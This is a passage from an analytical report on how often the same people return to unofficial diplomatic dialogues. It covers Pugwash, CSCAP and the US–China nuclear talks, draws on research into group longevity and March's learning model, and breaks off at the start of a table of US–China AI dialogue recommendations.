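The organisers also excluded some people themselves. Bertrand Russell, Linus Pauling and Leo Szilard, three of the project's most famous figures, all became less involved in the early 1960s after the Continuing Committee came to see them as troublesome. American members broke with Cyrus Eaton, the businessman who had paid for the first conference, because his public friendship with Nikita Khrushchev made them look partisan. The British-based physicist Eric Burhop had helped to set up Pugwash but stepped back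 because he feared that his left-wing politics would harm its reputation. This selection was likely to produce a returning group that was discreet and acceptable to governments, with fewer people who would embarrass them.

Sakharov was the most important absentee. He wrote to Pugwash in 1975 and again in 1982, after the authorities had exiled him to the closed city of Gorky. The second letter missed the anniversary meeting in Canada for which he wrote it and reached the West only months later. *Two Letters to the Pugwash*, a 2026 conference paper, treats the letters as criticism of both Soviet science diplomacy and the limits built into the Pugwash dialogue. The Western participants knew their Soviet colleagues well by then, but the Soviet state had controlled which colleagues they could get to know.

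All of a country's participants could also drop out. The sample of surnames includes a Chinese participant at the Moscow conference in November 1960 and then none until September 1986. China had broken with the Soviet Union in the meantime. No invitation policy could have kept the Chinese participants, and they and the other participants lost a generation of contact.

### A circle of veterans

In 1987, the physicist Frank Barnaby wrote in *The Pugwash Conference Turns 30* that Pugwash was already fading away. He argued that it had always been elitist and that its failure to attract young scientists would "prove fatal". He put the number of scientists who had ever attended a conference at about 1,000, out of 2.5 million in the world.

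Barnaby made this complaint as an insider, having attended 19 Pugwash meetings between 1967 and 1980. Kaplan, the organisation's secretary-general, replied in *Pugwash Is Alive and Well, Thank You* that recent annual conferences had drawn between 90 and 225 people and that Pugwash now held four to six smaller meetings a year, with about 30 people at each. These figures show that Pugwash was busy, but not whether it kept inviting the same people.

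One way to check is the list of participants, which gives no ages but shows how long ago each person first came. The following figures cover surnames from A to Cos at the six conferences that Pugwash held at five-year intervals.

| Conference | People in the sample | Had attended an earlier meeting | Median years since first meeting | First came ten or more years before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London, 1962 | 35 | 19 (54%) | 0 | – |
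| Ronneby, 1967 | 36 | 29 (81%) | 2 | 1 (3%) |
| Oxford, 1972 | 39 | 33 (85%) | 5 | 10 (26%) |
| Munich, 1977 | 40 | 32 (80%) | 4 | 10 (25%) |
| Warsaw, 1982 | 28 | 25 (89%) | 8 | 10 (36%) |
| Gmunden, 1987 | 37 | 33 (89%) | 14 | 26 (70%) |

These percentages count people who had attended any earlier Pugwash meeting, so they are not the returning share, which looks back only one round. They were already above 80% in 1967 and hardly moved for the next 20 years, so a convener who watched only that figure would have seen nothing wrong. The median length of service stayed at about five years or less until 1977, because enough people left and enough fairly recent recruits replaced them. Over the next ten years it rose by ten years, as it would have if nobody had joined or left.

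Only 16 of the 40 people in the Munich sample were at Gmunden. But many of the others at Gmunden were earlier participants returning after an absence, and only four of the 37 there were new to Pugwash.

The Gmunden conference marked the thirtieth anniversary, so the organisers may have invited more veterans than usual. At the previous year's conference, in Budapest, five of the 24 people in the sample were new and 12 had first come at least ten years before. The median time since first attending was between ten and eleven years. The anniversary therefore explains part of the jump, but Barnaby's complaint also holds for Budapest.

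Attendance totals also suggest that returning participants made up a growing share of those at Pugwash conferences. If 430 scientists had attended by 1967 and 1,000 by 1987, Pugwash gained about 43 new people a year in its first decade and about 28 a year in the next two, while its conferences grew. Both totals are round figures, and Barnaby may have counted differently from the organisation.

Kaplan's smaller meetings did bring in some younger people. Ashton Carter, a 31-year-old American physicist, first came to a symposium on strategic defences in London in December 1985 and was at Gmunden two years later. He became US secretary of defense in 2015. His recruitment to a specialist symposium suggests that the main conferences had few newcomers at least partly because of whom the leadership chose to invite.

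Long service helped participants get to know one another. Francesco Calogero, an Italian physicist who first attended Pugwash in 1965, became its secretary-general in 1989 and knew almost everyone. But later recruits could not share the founders' background. Many of the founders were physicists of roughly the same age who had built careers in the 1930s and lived through the Second World War, and some had known one another before it. Kraft and Sachse think that this familiarity made trust easier to build. Because many of the founders were close in age, they would also grow old and die at about the same time.

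The Soviet side of the missile defence discussions lost two participants in 1973. Artsimovich died in March and Millionshchikov in May, both aged 64. The Americans had spent a decade getting to know them. Doty's study group ended two years later, but the deaths may not have been the reason, because the governments were by then talking directly about arms control and had less need of a private group.

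### Waiting for Gorbachev

The dialogues are harder to call a success in the years after the ABM Treaty. American and Soviet participants continued to meet, and many knew one another well. But the Soviet Union deployed new medium-range missiles in Europe and invaded Afghanistan in 1979. The United States shelved the second SALT treaty, and in 1983 Soviet negotiators walked out of the Geneva arms talks. Experienced participants kept talking through these events but could not change either government's course.

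Returning participants also could not always learn what the other government was doing. The Soviet Union signed the convention banning biological weapons in 1972 and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Founders Pledge's *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy* suggests that more exchange between experts might have prevented this, since some Soviet officials believed that the Americans were cheating too. Some exchange did take place, through a Pugwash study group on biological warfare that met six times between 1965 and 1969, and through chemical warfare workshops in the 1970s and 1980s that Babievski attended regularly. But a Soviet scientist who didn't know about the secret programme could have misled the other participants while being honest, and one who did know could not have told them.

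CISAC began its talks in this bad period. The committee's American members were mostly scientists and former officials who understood weapons in detail, and they kept meeting their Soviet counterparts while official negotiations were suspended. The Soviet side included Evgeny Velikhov and Roald Sagdeev, two physicists who had no power to change policy under Brezhnev or his two immediate successors.

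After Mikhail Gorbachev took office in March 1985, Velikhov became one of his main scientific advisers, and Sagdeev advised him on space weapons. The timing suggests that these dialogue participants gained influence more because of the new leader than because the dialogue had improved. They had been making similar arguments for years to leaders who did not want to hear them.

But the earlier meetings may have given them information they could use when their chance came. Evangelista, whom Founders Pledge cites, found that the Soviet military kept even basic figures on the balance of forces so secret that civilian reformers had to get them from foreign contacts. The information later helped the reformers win arguments under Gorbachev. Conveners usually hope for a different kind of transfer. A meeting in 1982 might have no visible result until 1987, and none at all if a leader opposed to reform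 had come to power. Founders Pledge recommends grants for Track II dialogues, so it has an interest in such delayed benefits, but the evidence about Soviet secrecy comes from Evangelista's research.

The most important decision of those years again concerned missile defence. Gorbachev had refused to sign any agreement on medium-range missiles unless the United States also limited its Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against missiles. Several Soviet scientists told him that the shield would not work and cheap countermeasures could defeat it. In February 1987 he dropped the condition, and that December the two countries signed a treaty abolishing the missiles. Velikhov and Sagdeev had discussed the subject with Americans for years. Sakharov publicly argued for the same step just after Gorbachev released him from exile, where the state had cut him off from foreign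 colleagues for almost seven years. Scientists could therefore reach this advice through regular contact with Americans or through their own knowledge of physics.

The Dartmouth Conference had a more direct link to power. In 1981 it set up a Regional Conflicts Task Force, where a smaller group could meet regularly to discuss places such as Afghanistan and the Middle East. Harold Saunders, whose five-stage method grew out of this work, led the Americans. Yevgeny Primakov, director of the Soviet Institute of Oriental Studies, led the Soviets. Primakov joined Gorbachev's inner circle at the end of the 1980s and later became Russia's foreign minister and then prime minister.

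Primakov's rise gave the Americans an acquaintance at the highest level, but there is little public evidence that he changed a particular policy because of what he had heard in the task force. His rise also took him away from the meetings, and Gennady Chufrin, a colleague from the same institute, took over as co-chair. The group continued, and in 1993, after the Soviet Union had dissolved, its members started the dialogue in Tajikistan.

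## Returning participants in Asia-Pacific security dialogues

The institutes that built standing security dialogues in the Asia-Pacific in the 1980s and 1990s usually gave seats to other institutes or to government offices, which then decided whom to send. An institute could replace its delegate without losing its seat, or send the same person for twenty years. The Cold War groups, by contrast, mostly invited individuals.

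By 1993–94, the region had more than one unofficial security meeting a week, according to *Assessing Track 2 Diplomacy in the Asia-Pacific Region* (Ball and Kwa, 2010), a collection of studies of the region's best-known dialogue network. Desmond Ball, an Australian strategist, had co-chaired the network, and Kwa Chong Guan had headed its Singapore committee. Both had an interest in the network's reputation, but they reprinted some of its sharpest critics.

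### Who holds the seats

Think tanks from the five original members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) founded the ASEAN Institutes of Strategic and International Studies (ASEAN-ISIS) in September 1984. The network later grew to ten institutes, one for each country then in ASEAN. According to the Japan Economic Foundation, the founding institutes are formally independent of their governments, but several of the newer ones are government departments. The network has consulted with ASEAN's senior officials every year since 1993. It also runs the Asia-Pacific Roundtable, an annual conference of about 300 people, where its regular participants can meet people from outside the network.

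Many participants in the Northeast Asia Cooperation Dialogue attend because of the jobs they hold. Susan Shirk of the University of California, San Diego, started the dialogue in 1993 for the United States, China, Japan, Russia and the two Koreas. Diplomats and defence officials attend in a private capacity alongside scholars, so a delegate may change when a ministry reassigns an official. North Korea helped to plan the dialogue but did not attend a full meeting until 2002. Until then, the other participants could get to know one another there but not the North Koreans, whose nuclear programme was one of their main worries.

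The Council for Security Cooperation in the Asia Pacific (CSCAP) is the largest of the three. Strategic studies institutes from ten countries founded it in Kuala Lumpur in June 1993. Each country has a national committee based at one institute, and by 2009 there were 21 committees. Their combined membership rose from 452 people in 1995 to about 750 in 2000, but only a small fraction attended any one meeting. Members call CSCAP Track II, though much of its work is Track 1.5 because serving officials attend.

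CSCAP's main audience is the ASEAN Regional Forum (ARF), the official security forum that ASEAN started in 1994. CSCAP's founders wanted officials to take part from the beginning. They thought an idea's chance of being carried out should count as much as its merit.

### How CSCAP committees choose delegates

In 2000 and 2001, the American political scientist Sheldon Simon interviewed members of CSCAP committees from 11 countries. In *Evaluating Track II Approaches to Security Diplomacy in the Asia Pacific* (2001), he found some support for the idea that such experts give governments new ideas and early warnings. But the interviews, which Ball and Kwa reprint in a 2002 version, also show how few people decided who belonged.

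In Indonesia, the home institute chose the members, most of whom had worked together for years. Simon thought this made them comfortable with one another but might limit new thinking. Thailand's academic members came mainly from two Bangkok universities. South Korea's committee had more than 60 members, but fewer than ten controlled it, and a prominent member said that the community had "become static". One well-known Malaysian specialist, who thought the home institute had a monopoly, was regularly invited to the Singapore committee's meetings but heard nothing about the Malaysian committee's.

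The Chinese Foreign Ministry vetted the people its committee sent to working groups. Of the 45 members on China's list in 2001, 15 worked at universities or at think tanks outside government agencies, and only one came from outside Beijing.

The funding arrangements also favour established institutes. The American committee had no government subsidy and let almost any member who could pay for the trip attend a working group. A committee that proposed a topic had to find the money to study it. Someone whose employer already has a grant to study maritime security can therefore keep coming back, while an equally good specialist without a grant may never attend.

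Ball's list of committees records 57 co-chair posts in working and study groups up to 2009. The ten founding committees held 44 of them, or 77%, while seven of the 21 committees had held none. The founders had been members for longer, which explains some of this difference. Newcomers could also get posts. India became a full member only in 2000 but had four by 2009.

This arrangement keeps institutes in place more reliably than people. Simon pointed out that national delegations had no guarantee of continuity, because attendance depended on money, availability and interest in the subject. The co-chairs also rotated. Between 1994 and 2010, eight people served as the co-chair from outside ASEAN. Six people shared the eight terms on the ASEAN side, with Jusuf Wanandi of Indonesia and Carolina Hernandez of the Philippines each serving twice.

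### What CSCAP achieved on preventive diplomacy

CSCAP's clearest success was its definition of preventive diplomacy, which means using diplomacy to stop disputes between states from arising, turning violent or spreading. In 1995 the ARF's governments adopted a plan to build confidence first, then practise preventive diplomacy and eventually resolve conflicts, but they could not agree on what preventive diplomacy involved.

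CSCAP's working group on confidence-building measures began discussing the question in October 1996. Ralph Cossa of the Pacific Forum, a research institute in Honolulu, co-chaired the group from its first meeting in 1994. In May 1997 the group invited ARF officials to join the discussion, and that September CSCAP organised a conference on the subject for the ARF.

The decisive meeting was in Bangkok in early 1999. The group scheduled it immediately before a meeting of ARF officials in the same city, and people from 19 of the ARF's 22 members came. Specialists and officials debated the definition together, a small group of non-officials wrote a draft, and the full meeting amended it. The officials had the amended text when they began their own meeting the next day. After another workshop in 2000, the ARF adopted a working definition and a set of principles in 2001.

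The principles are very cautious. They forbid mediators to use coercion, act without the parties' consent, or interfere in a state's internal affairs. Most of the CSCAP members Simon interviewed thought that ARF governments did not trust one another enough to put even these principles into practice. Nearly ten years later, Cossa was still recommending ways for the ARF to apply them. The governments had adopted CSCAP's wording but had not changed their behaviour much.

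Continuity probably helped the work on preventive diplomacy, because the same co-chair could take the draft from one meeting to the next and knew which officials to invite. But the group had the same leadership when it proposed a regional arms register, and that proposal failed because China thought it was too close to an intelligence operation. The main difference was what governments were willing to accept. The ASEAN Regional Forum had asked for help with preventive diplomacy.

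Another working group, on maritime cooperation, had a similar experience. In December 1997 it published guidelines that mostly restated ordinary practice at sea. The group's Australian co-chair told Simon that the ARF's maritime experts rejected the guidelines, apparently because an American naval officer thought new rules might restrict the US Navy.

### New groups with familiar leaders

By the early 2000s, CSCAP's leaders thought its five working groups had become too permanent. The groups had held more than 70 meetings. In December 2003, the two co-chairs reported that some groups felt obliged to stay active even after meeting their original objectives. CSCAP closed all five by mid-2004 and replaced them with study groups that had narrower subjects and a two-year limit.

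The subjects changed more than the leadership did:

| Working group (co-chairs) | Later study groups on related subjects (co-chairs) |
|---|---|
| Maritime cooperation (Australia, Indonesia) | Maritime capacity building, then maritime cooperation (Australia, India, Indonesia for both) |
| Transnational crime (Australia, Philippines, Thailand) | Human trafficking (the same three), then crime hubs (the same three and New Zealand) |
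| Confidence-building measures (Singapore, South Korea, United States) | Weapons of mass destruction (Singapore and the United States, with Vietnam later replacing Singapore) |
| North Pacific (Canada, Japan) | Security frameworks in Northeast Asia (China, Japan, South Korea, United States), then security governance there (China, Japan, South Korea) |

Eight of the ten co-chairing committees in the left-hand column also co-chaired the first study group to take up related work. The group on weapons of mass destruction found its own funding and was still meeting at the end of 2009, more than four years after its first session. Cossa was its American co-chair, 15 years after taking on the same role in the older group.

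In 2009 CSCAP cut the time limit for groups to a year, or 18 months at most, with the stated aim of stopping them from perpetuating themselves. It made an exception for groups whose subjects matched the ARF's continuing concerns. The exception made sense for an organisation whose purpose was to advise the ARF, but it also meant that groups with close links to officials could last longest.

### The autonomy dilemma

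In a 2000 article that Ball and Kwa discuss and reprint, the Philippine political scientist Herman Kraft argued that ASEAN-ISIS and CSCAP owed much of their success in the 1990s to their links with governments, but that these links had also made them less able to think critically. He called this the "autonomy dilemma". An unofficial group needs officials to listen, so it may stop saying anything they don't want to hear. Kraft thought that by the end of the decade the more interesting ideas were coming from campaigning and civil society groups, often called Track III, and that ASEAN-ISIS and CSCAP could regain some independence by working with them.

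Simon's interviews contain several examples. At a North Pacific meeting, someone tried to get past an argument over missile defence by treating it as a confidence-building question, but others dismissed this as impractical. A member of the crime group proposed a study of corruption, and the group rejected it as too sensitive. Canadian officials told Canada's committee that the unofficial experts were often more conservative than the governments. China kept its relationship with Taiwan off the agenda, although that dispute was the most likely to cause a war.

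The return of the same participants only partly explains a group's dependence on governments. A first-time delegate vetted by a foreign ministry may be more careful than a returning participant with tenure. A group could therefore replace half its members and remain just as dependent on governments if the same ministries and institutes chose the replacements.

Defenders reply that dependence on officials was part of the arrangement from the start. Without officials, the Bangkok draft would probably have become another conference paper. Simon thought CSCAP's discussions might matter more for easing suspicions than for their recommendations. This is plausible but almost impossible to check, and it would let any dialogue count as a success as long as people kept attending.

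Kraft stayed involved despite this criticism and, as co-chair of CSCAP's study group on climate change, presented its approach at an official ARF seminar in 2009. Members put up with the constraint for the chance to speak at official meetings like this one.

In 2003 Brian Job, a Canadian scholar and then CSCAP's co-chair, wrote that Track II institutions needed to adapt to generational change and bring in civil society. CSCAP did more about generational change. The Pacific Forum began a programme for people up to the age of 35 in 2004, and by September 2009 more than 300 had attended security conferences through it. Sixteen joined the study group on weapons of mass destruction for its Jakarta meeting in 2007, and in 2009 one of the three American delegates to CSCAP's governing committee came from the programme. The figure of 300 doesn't show how many went on to attend regularly.

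Competition was another difficulty. Brendan Taylor and Anthony Milner, who had reviewed the region's Track II dialogues with Ball in 2006, suggested in the 2010 collection that CSCAP had become something of "a victim of its own success", because it had to compete for attention with the forums it had encouraged governments to create. A more sceptical assessment in *Review of International Political Economy*, *When does track two matter?* (2010), drew on extensive interviews and found little evidence that ASEAN-ISIS and CSCAP still had much influence.

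Both networks have survived, but doubts about their strength remain. In March 2025, an article from Singapore's S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS 2025) called for greater effort to reinforce them. The school hosts CSCAP's Singapore committee, so it would benefit from that effort, but it is also well placed to notice weakness.

Insiders may value repeat attendance partly because it teaches people how to behave. Berezhnova (2022), in *The point is to not be diplomatic*, interviewed 18 members of Asia-Pacific Track II networks and described how participants rely on tacit knowledge to constantly balance diplomatic and undiplomatic behaviour. A regular may know whether a blunt question will start a useful argument or end the conversation. If so, newcomers need practice as well as a briefing. However, Berezhnova found interviewees through referrals from other people in the networks,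 so those who had dropped out were probably harder to reach.

### The US–China nuclear dialogue, 2004–2019

The closest precedent for today's AI dialogues is a series of unofficial talks on nuclear weapons that Americans and Chinese held for 15 years. The two governments had no sustained official talks on the subject. The United States began sponsoring the unofficial series in 2004, mainly to learn what China wanted and to prepare the way for official talks. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, a Pentagon body that deals with weapons of mass destruction, paid for almost all of the series.

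The Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington ran the first meetings of this Track 1.5 US-China nuclear dialogue, and the Pacific Forum then took over with the Naval Postgraduate School. They had two Chinese partners. *Track-2 and Track-1.5 US-China Strategic Nuclear Dialogues* (Santoro, 2022) links the China Foundation for International and Strategic Studies to the Chinese military, and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association to the Foreign Ministry. Serving officials and officers from both countries took part alongside retired ones and scholars.

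The fullest account is *On the Value of Nuclear Dialogue with China* (2020), by David Santoro and Robert Gromoll, who were both regular participants. Santoro helped to organise the dialogue for the Pacific Forum, and Gromoll was a State Department official. The agency that had paid for the dialogue also sponsored their review. These ties gave them reasons to be generous, so their criticisms are more convincing than their praise.

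The organisers tried to build a community of regulars. In the early meetings the Chinese delegates read out prepared positions, especially on Taiwan. After about three to five years, the two sides trusted each other enough to talk candidly in the corridors, where Chinese participants would say that a policy was under review or that people in Beijing were arguing about it. That probably took fewer than the six to ten rounds implied by the dialogue's later pace of two meetings a year, because the first three Beijing meetings were two years apart.

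From the late 2000s, Chinese delegates began to disagree with one another in front of the Americans. These disagreements showed the Americans which views had support in China and which were only the official line. Because the Americans had been meeting much the same people for almost a decade, they could also tell when the Chinese delegates were angrier or more confident than usual, and ask whether Chinese policy was about to change.

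The Chinese military joined gradually. Nobody from its nuclear missile force came to the first few meetings. Later its representatives sat along the back wall and rarely spoke. Eventually they moved to the table and presented papers, with retired officers doing so before serving ones. This let the officers and their superiors see what the dialogue was like before they risked saying anything in it.

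Some of the frankness came from the format. Santoro and Gromoll found that small groups and tabletop exercises (simulations of an imaginary crisis) were especially good at getting Chinese participants to speak freely. Organisers can use these methods with newcomers too.

The participants also spent four to five years working out what basic terms meant, around the time scientists from both countries were compiling their nuclear glossary. To the Chinese, "deterrence" suggested blackmail, so American talk of strengthening it alarmed them. "Strategic stability" caused more trouble. The Americans meant a situation in which neither side has a reason to use nuclear weapons first or start an arms race, but the Chinese took the term as a claim about the whole distribution of power in the world and suspected that the Americans wanted to stop China's rise.

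Once the participants understood each other, they could identify what they disagreed about. The Chinese participants wanted the United States to accept "mutual vulnerability", meaning that each country could always retaliate against the other. Senior American participants readily agreed that this was already a fact, but explained that no president could say so in public without upsetting Congress and allies such as Japan, which rely on American nuclear protection. The Chinese participants kept asking. The two sides did not reach an agreement, but it was useful for each to learn why the other would not move.

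Even well-informed regulars could not speak for their government's future decisions. Chinese participants said China would never seek as many nuclear weapons as the United States and American fears of a "sprint to parity" were unfounded. The Pentagon later estimated that China's stockpile had grown from the low 200s in 2020 to more than 600 warheads by mid-2024. That is still far from parity, so the assurance may have been honest, but an American who took it to mean slow growth would have been wrong.

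### Why the nuclear dialogue stopped

The dialogue never led to official talks, which were its main purpose. The two presidents had agreed on nuclear talks in 2006, but no sustained talks followed. After a friendly summit in 2013, many Chinese participants told the Americans that they would recommend official talks to Beijing, and the organisers were ready to draft an agenda. Cossa, Glosserman and Santoro (2015) called for official talks in the subtitle of their report on the February 2015 round, *US-China Strategic Nuclear Relations: Time to Move to Track-1 Dialogue*.

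Beijing still refused to hold official talks. It expected Washington to press it for details of its forces, and it thought it had more to lose as the weaker nuclear power. The dialogue was meant to lead to official talks, but in time the Chinese side began to say these were unnecessary because the unofficial ones worked so well. One Chinese participant admitted that Beijing "was not listening to us".

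By 2016 the Americans were losing patience. The Chinese hosts did not hold the Beijing meeting planned for autumn 2018. At the Hawaii meeting in May 2019, the Chinese delegation was noticeably more junior and nobody came from the missile force, possibly because of American sanctions or visa trouble. When the hosts would not commit to a Beijing meeting that autumn either, the American sponsor gave them until March 2020 to reschedule. The American side suspended the series when they missed that deadline.

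A June 2024 Reuters report, published in The Express Tribune as *US and China hold first informal nuclear talks in 5 years* (2024), gives a shorter explanation: the Trump administration withdrew the funding in 2019. The two accounts are compatible, since a single American agency paid for nearly everything and the dialogue could not continue in the same form once that agency lost patience. The participants' familiarity with one another did not protect the dialogue, because none of them controlled the money or the Chinese invitations.

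Whether the 15 years of talks were worthwhile depends on the standard. In 2014 the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) reviewed unofficial nuclear talks with China and judged them worth continuing. IDA was not a disinterested judge, since the Center for Global Security Research (CGSR), at an American nuclear weapons laboratory, lists it among the organisations that the same Pentagon agency had enlisted to convene such talks. Santoro and Gromoll call the record mixed. They think that China received more information but that most of it was already public in the United States, while the Americans learned things they could not have read anywhere.

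### What happened to the relationships

Santoro and Gromoll predicted in 2020 that the relationships between the two groups of strategists would probably last. Some relationships did last, at least between institutes. Academics from both countries met in Beijing in autumn 2019, after the last officially sponsored round. The Chinese arms control association, one of the two original partners, began a separate dialogue on nuclear security in 2018 with the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit. NTI reports that the two organizations met near Beijing in January 2024, their first in-person meeting since the pandemic. The association also worked with CGSR to review two decades of nuclear dialogue.

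The American and Chinese governments held their own arms control talks in Washington on 6 November 2023. Kuramitsu (2023) reported in *China, U.S. Hold Rare Arms Control Talks* that these were the first in nearly five years and produced no specific result. The unofficial series resumed four months later in a Shanghai hotel, with Santoro as the American organiser. The American delegation consisted of about half a dozen former officials and scholars, according to The News International's *US, China hold first informal nuclear talks in 5 years, eyeing Taiwan*, another printing of the Reuters report.

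The Chinese participants told the Americans that China was absolutely convinced it could win a conventional war over Taiwan without using nuclear weapons. This was frank for a first meeting after five years, and it suggests that the gap had not made everyone return to reading prepared positions. It could also have been a message that Beijing wanted delivered. Santoro spoke of "frustrations" on both sides but said that they saw reason to keep talking and were planning more discussions for 2025, according to MTV Lebanon's *U.S. and China hold first informal nuclear talks in 5 years*.

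Santoro concluded in the 2022 paper that unofficial talks should work towards an official nuclear dialogue and then support it, rather than be sideshows to official talks or substitutes for them. That remains difficult. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences (2026) held US–China nuclear dialogues in 2025, and the participants hoped that Trump and Xi would discuss nuclear weapons when they next met. The two leaders met that October and talked mainly about the economy.

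## How a fixed group runs out of new ideas

When Americans in the US–China nuclear dialogue first explained why no president could publicly accept mutual vulnerability, the Chinese side learned something about American politics. After years of repetition, both sides could probably predict what the other would say on the subject.

As members learn each other's positions, they have less reason to ask about them. They also start to rely on each other for information, so if one member is the expert on chips, the others may stop asking anyone else, and the group then knows only what that member knows about chips. Old compromises also accumulate, because people who spent two days agreeing on a sentence don't want to reopen it and tend to carry it into the next text. When the Digital Economy dialogue met in November 2021, the participants built on the results of the previous round, according to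 the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations. That saves time, but a member who no longer believes part of the old agreement has to restart an argument to change it.

Most of the research on this process concerns engineers and scientists, not diplomats.

### Fifty engineering teams

Katz (1980) compared 50 project groups of 3 to 15 members at the research facility of a large American company. The study appeared in *The Influence of Group Longevity on Project Communication and Project Performance*, a working paper that preceded a 1982 journal article. On one randomly chosen day a week for 15 weeks, the engineers listed everyone they had talked to about work. Nine senior managers, who did not know the study's purpose, rated the groups they knew on a seven-point scale.

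Katz measured a group's age by the average time its members had spent on the project. The managers gave the highest ratings to groups that averaged two to four years. Groups under 18 months did worse, probably because their members were still learning to work together. None of the ten groups that averaged five years or more scored above average. Three earlier studies had found a similar rise and fall, with the peak at about 16 months in one and at three to four years in the others.

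Members of the long-lived groups talked less to each other, to other divisions such as marketing, and to professionals outside the company. Katz thought they were losing touch with the people most likely to challenge their habits. Engineers already called the attitude behind this "Not Invented Here." *An Empirical Test of the Not Invented Here (NIH) Syndrome* (Katz and Allen, 1980) describes it as a stable group's belief that it has a monopoly on knowledge in its field.

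The engineers' ages did not explain the decline. As far as Katz could tell, a lack of ability did not explain it either, because members of the long-lived groups were later promoted about as often as members of the groups in the middle range. Long-serving engineers in newer groups talked to outsiders about as much as their newer colleagues did. A convener may therefore be able to keep a few veterans without isolating the group, as long as enough of the others are fairly new.

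Katz compared different groups at one time and did not follow any group as it aged. The evidence that reduced communication caused the low ratings is also limited, because something else may have lowered the older groups' ratings too. Once Katz had allowed for communication, adding a group's age did not improve the prediction of its rating by a statistically significant amount. But among the 17 groups that improved existing products, adding age still raised the correlation from 0.38 to 0.56, and with so few groups, a real effect of age could easily fail a significance test.

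### March's model of learning

Newcomers usually know less than the people they replace. March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, used a computer model to show how newcomers can still increase what an organisation knows.

The model's world consists of 30 facts, each of which is either true or false. The organisation has 50 members and an official view, which March called the "code". A member can be right, wrong or undecided about each fact. Members start with random beliefs, and the code starts with no view on anything. Two things then happen in each period:

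1. Where a member differs from the code's view, the member adopts that view with probability p₁.
2. The code can change to match the members who are right about more facts than it is. If most of them disagree with the code on a fact, it switches to their view with probability 1 − (1 − p₂)ᵏ. Here k is the number of these better-informed members who disagree with the code, minus the number who agree.

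If p₂ is 0.5 and k is 2, for example, the code has a 75% chance of switching.

Nobody in the model can check the facts directly. Members improve by copying the code, including its mistakes, and the code improves only through members who differ from it. Eventually everyone agrees and learning stops. Any mistakes still in the code then remain, because nobody is left who disagrees with it. Fast learners make this more likely, since they give up correct minority views before those views enter the code.

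March then added turnover. In each period, every member had the same chance of leaving and being replaced by a newcomer with random beliefs. Turnover lowered the average member's knowledge, but when members learned quickly, a moderate amount made the code more accurate. When they learned slowly, turnover only made the code less accurate, because the slow learners already supplied enough disagreement and many people left before they had learned much.

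Suppose the code is right on 24 of the 30 facts. A newcomer starts out right on ten of them, on average, which is too few to influence the code. But the newcomer soon adopts nearly all of the code's views, and may keep one original belief that is correct where the code is wrong. The newcomer would then be right on 25 facts, so the code can adopt that belief. The most useful newcomers in the model are people who have learned most of what the group knows and still disagree about something.

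Turnover matters more when the world changes. March ran a version in which each of the 30 facts had a 2% chance of reversing in each period. Without turnover, the code's accuracy rose for a while, then fell until it was no better than guessing. When 10% of the members left in each period, the code stayed moderately accurate.

Recruits who already share the group's views help much less. Replacing a delegate with a colleague from the same office, as several Chinese institutions did for the Digital Economy dialogue's Washington round, could therefore have less effect. March also noticed a conflict of interest. In a changing world, each person does best with a secure place in an organisation where others come and go. Delegation leaders who help choose participants have an obvious reason to prefer that arrangement.

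A later simulation, *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, added more features of real organisations and again found that a low level of turnover helped. Its results also favoured using recent performance instead of seniority to choose who makes policy, particularly when conditions change quickly.

A convener cannot work out from either simulation how many people to replace. Delegates learn about the world from their own jobs between rounds, which the members in March's model could not do. A convener also has no list of correct answers for identifying the best-informed delegates.

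### Veterans, beginners and repeat partners

In *Team Assembly Mechanisms Determine Collaboration Network Structure and Team Performance* (2005), Guimerà, Uzzi and colleagues studied how people form teams for Broadway musicals and scientific papers. They compared 32 journals in four sciences to see which teams did well. In social psychology, economics and ecology, journals with more-cited articles had a higher proportion of experienced authors, but those authors were less likely to work with the same partners again. Neither pattern appeared in astronomy.

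Conveners can easily overlook that someone new to their group may already be experienced in dialogue. When Xiao Qian joined the Digital Economy dialogue in 2025, she was new to the group but had a lot of experience in talks with Americans on AI. If the pattern in the three sciences also holds for dialogues, people like her are especially valuable recruits.

In *Team formation and team performance*, Liu, Jaiswal and colleagues (2022) analyzed more than 43 million papers. For each paper, they calculated the share of author pairs who had not published together in the previous 20 years. Papers attracted the most citations over ten years when about 30% of the pairs were new.

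The benefit was small, though. The estimates imply that a paper with this mix gets roughly 3% more citations than one whose authors have all worked together before, while a paper whose authors are all new to each other gets roughly 14% fewer. In teams of ten or more, citations kept rising with the share of new pairs, which might suggest that dialogues of 20 or more people would also benefit from more new pairs. The best share varied by field, from 9% in mathematics to 46% in history, so it would be unwise to apply any of these percentages to diplomacy.

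Complete beginners seem to have a different effect from experienced newcomers. *Beginner's Charm* (Kamal and Baten, 2025), a study of 29 million articles, found that teams with more first-time authors produced more "disruptive" work, meaning work that changes a field's direction instead of reinforcing it. They drew on less popular sources and combined them in more unusual ways. The correlation was only 0.11, and these teams' papers were cited less overall.

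The people most likely to write something unusual may not be those most likely to get it accepted. A dialogue sometimes needs an idea neither government has considered, and sometimes wording both can accept. All three studies report correlations, which may have other causes. For example, experienced scientists may get into better journals partly because editors know their names.

### A few days a year

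People who attended all of the fifth to eighth rounds of the Digital Economy dialogue spent at most ten days in session together over almost three years. Katz's best groups had worked together full-time for two to four years. At the dialogue's pace, its members would need more than a century to share as many working days as an engineering team does in two years.

Katz's engineers worked together almost every day, so his study can't show whether people grow stale because of the time they spend together or because of the years that pass. If time together is the cause, dialogue groups have hardly begun to grow stale. But if it is the passing years, these regulars were already in the range where Katz's groups did best, and anyone who had attended since 2019 was beyond it.

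Delegates also spend the rest of the year among other people. An engineer can stop talking to outsiders, but a delegate who works at a chip company will keep hearing about chips. But a group that meets for two days has little time to absorb what its members have learned since the last round, and the previous agreement may be the only thing they all remember clearly. A dialogue could therefore keep well-informed members and still reuse old text.

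A group can repeat itself without having run out of ideas. The American scientists who opposed missile defences had to make the same case to Soviet colleagues for years. If governments ignore a good proposal, a group has a reason to make it again.

### AI recommendations in 2023, 2024 and 2025

The agreements from the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' Digital Economy dialogue show which proposals persisted and which were new. The table lists the main AI recommendations and a related one on cyberattacks from the 2024 discussion of semiconductors.

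| Subject | Suzhou, December 2023 | Washington, October 2024 | Beijing, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared language | English–Chinese glossary | – | Common ground on "safety" and "security" |
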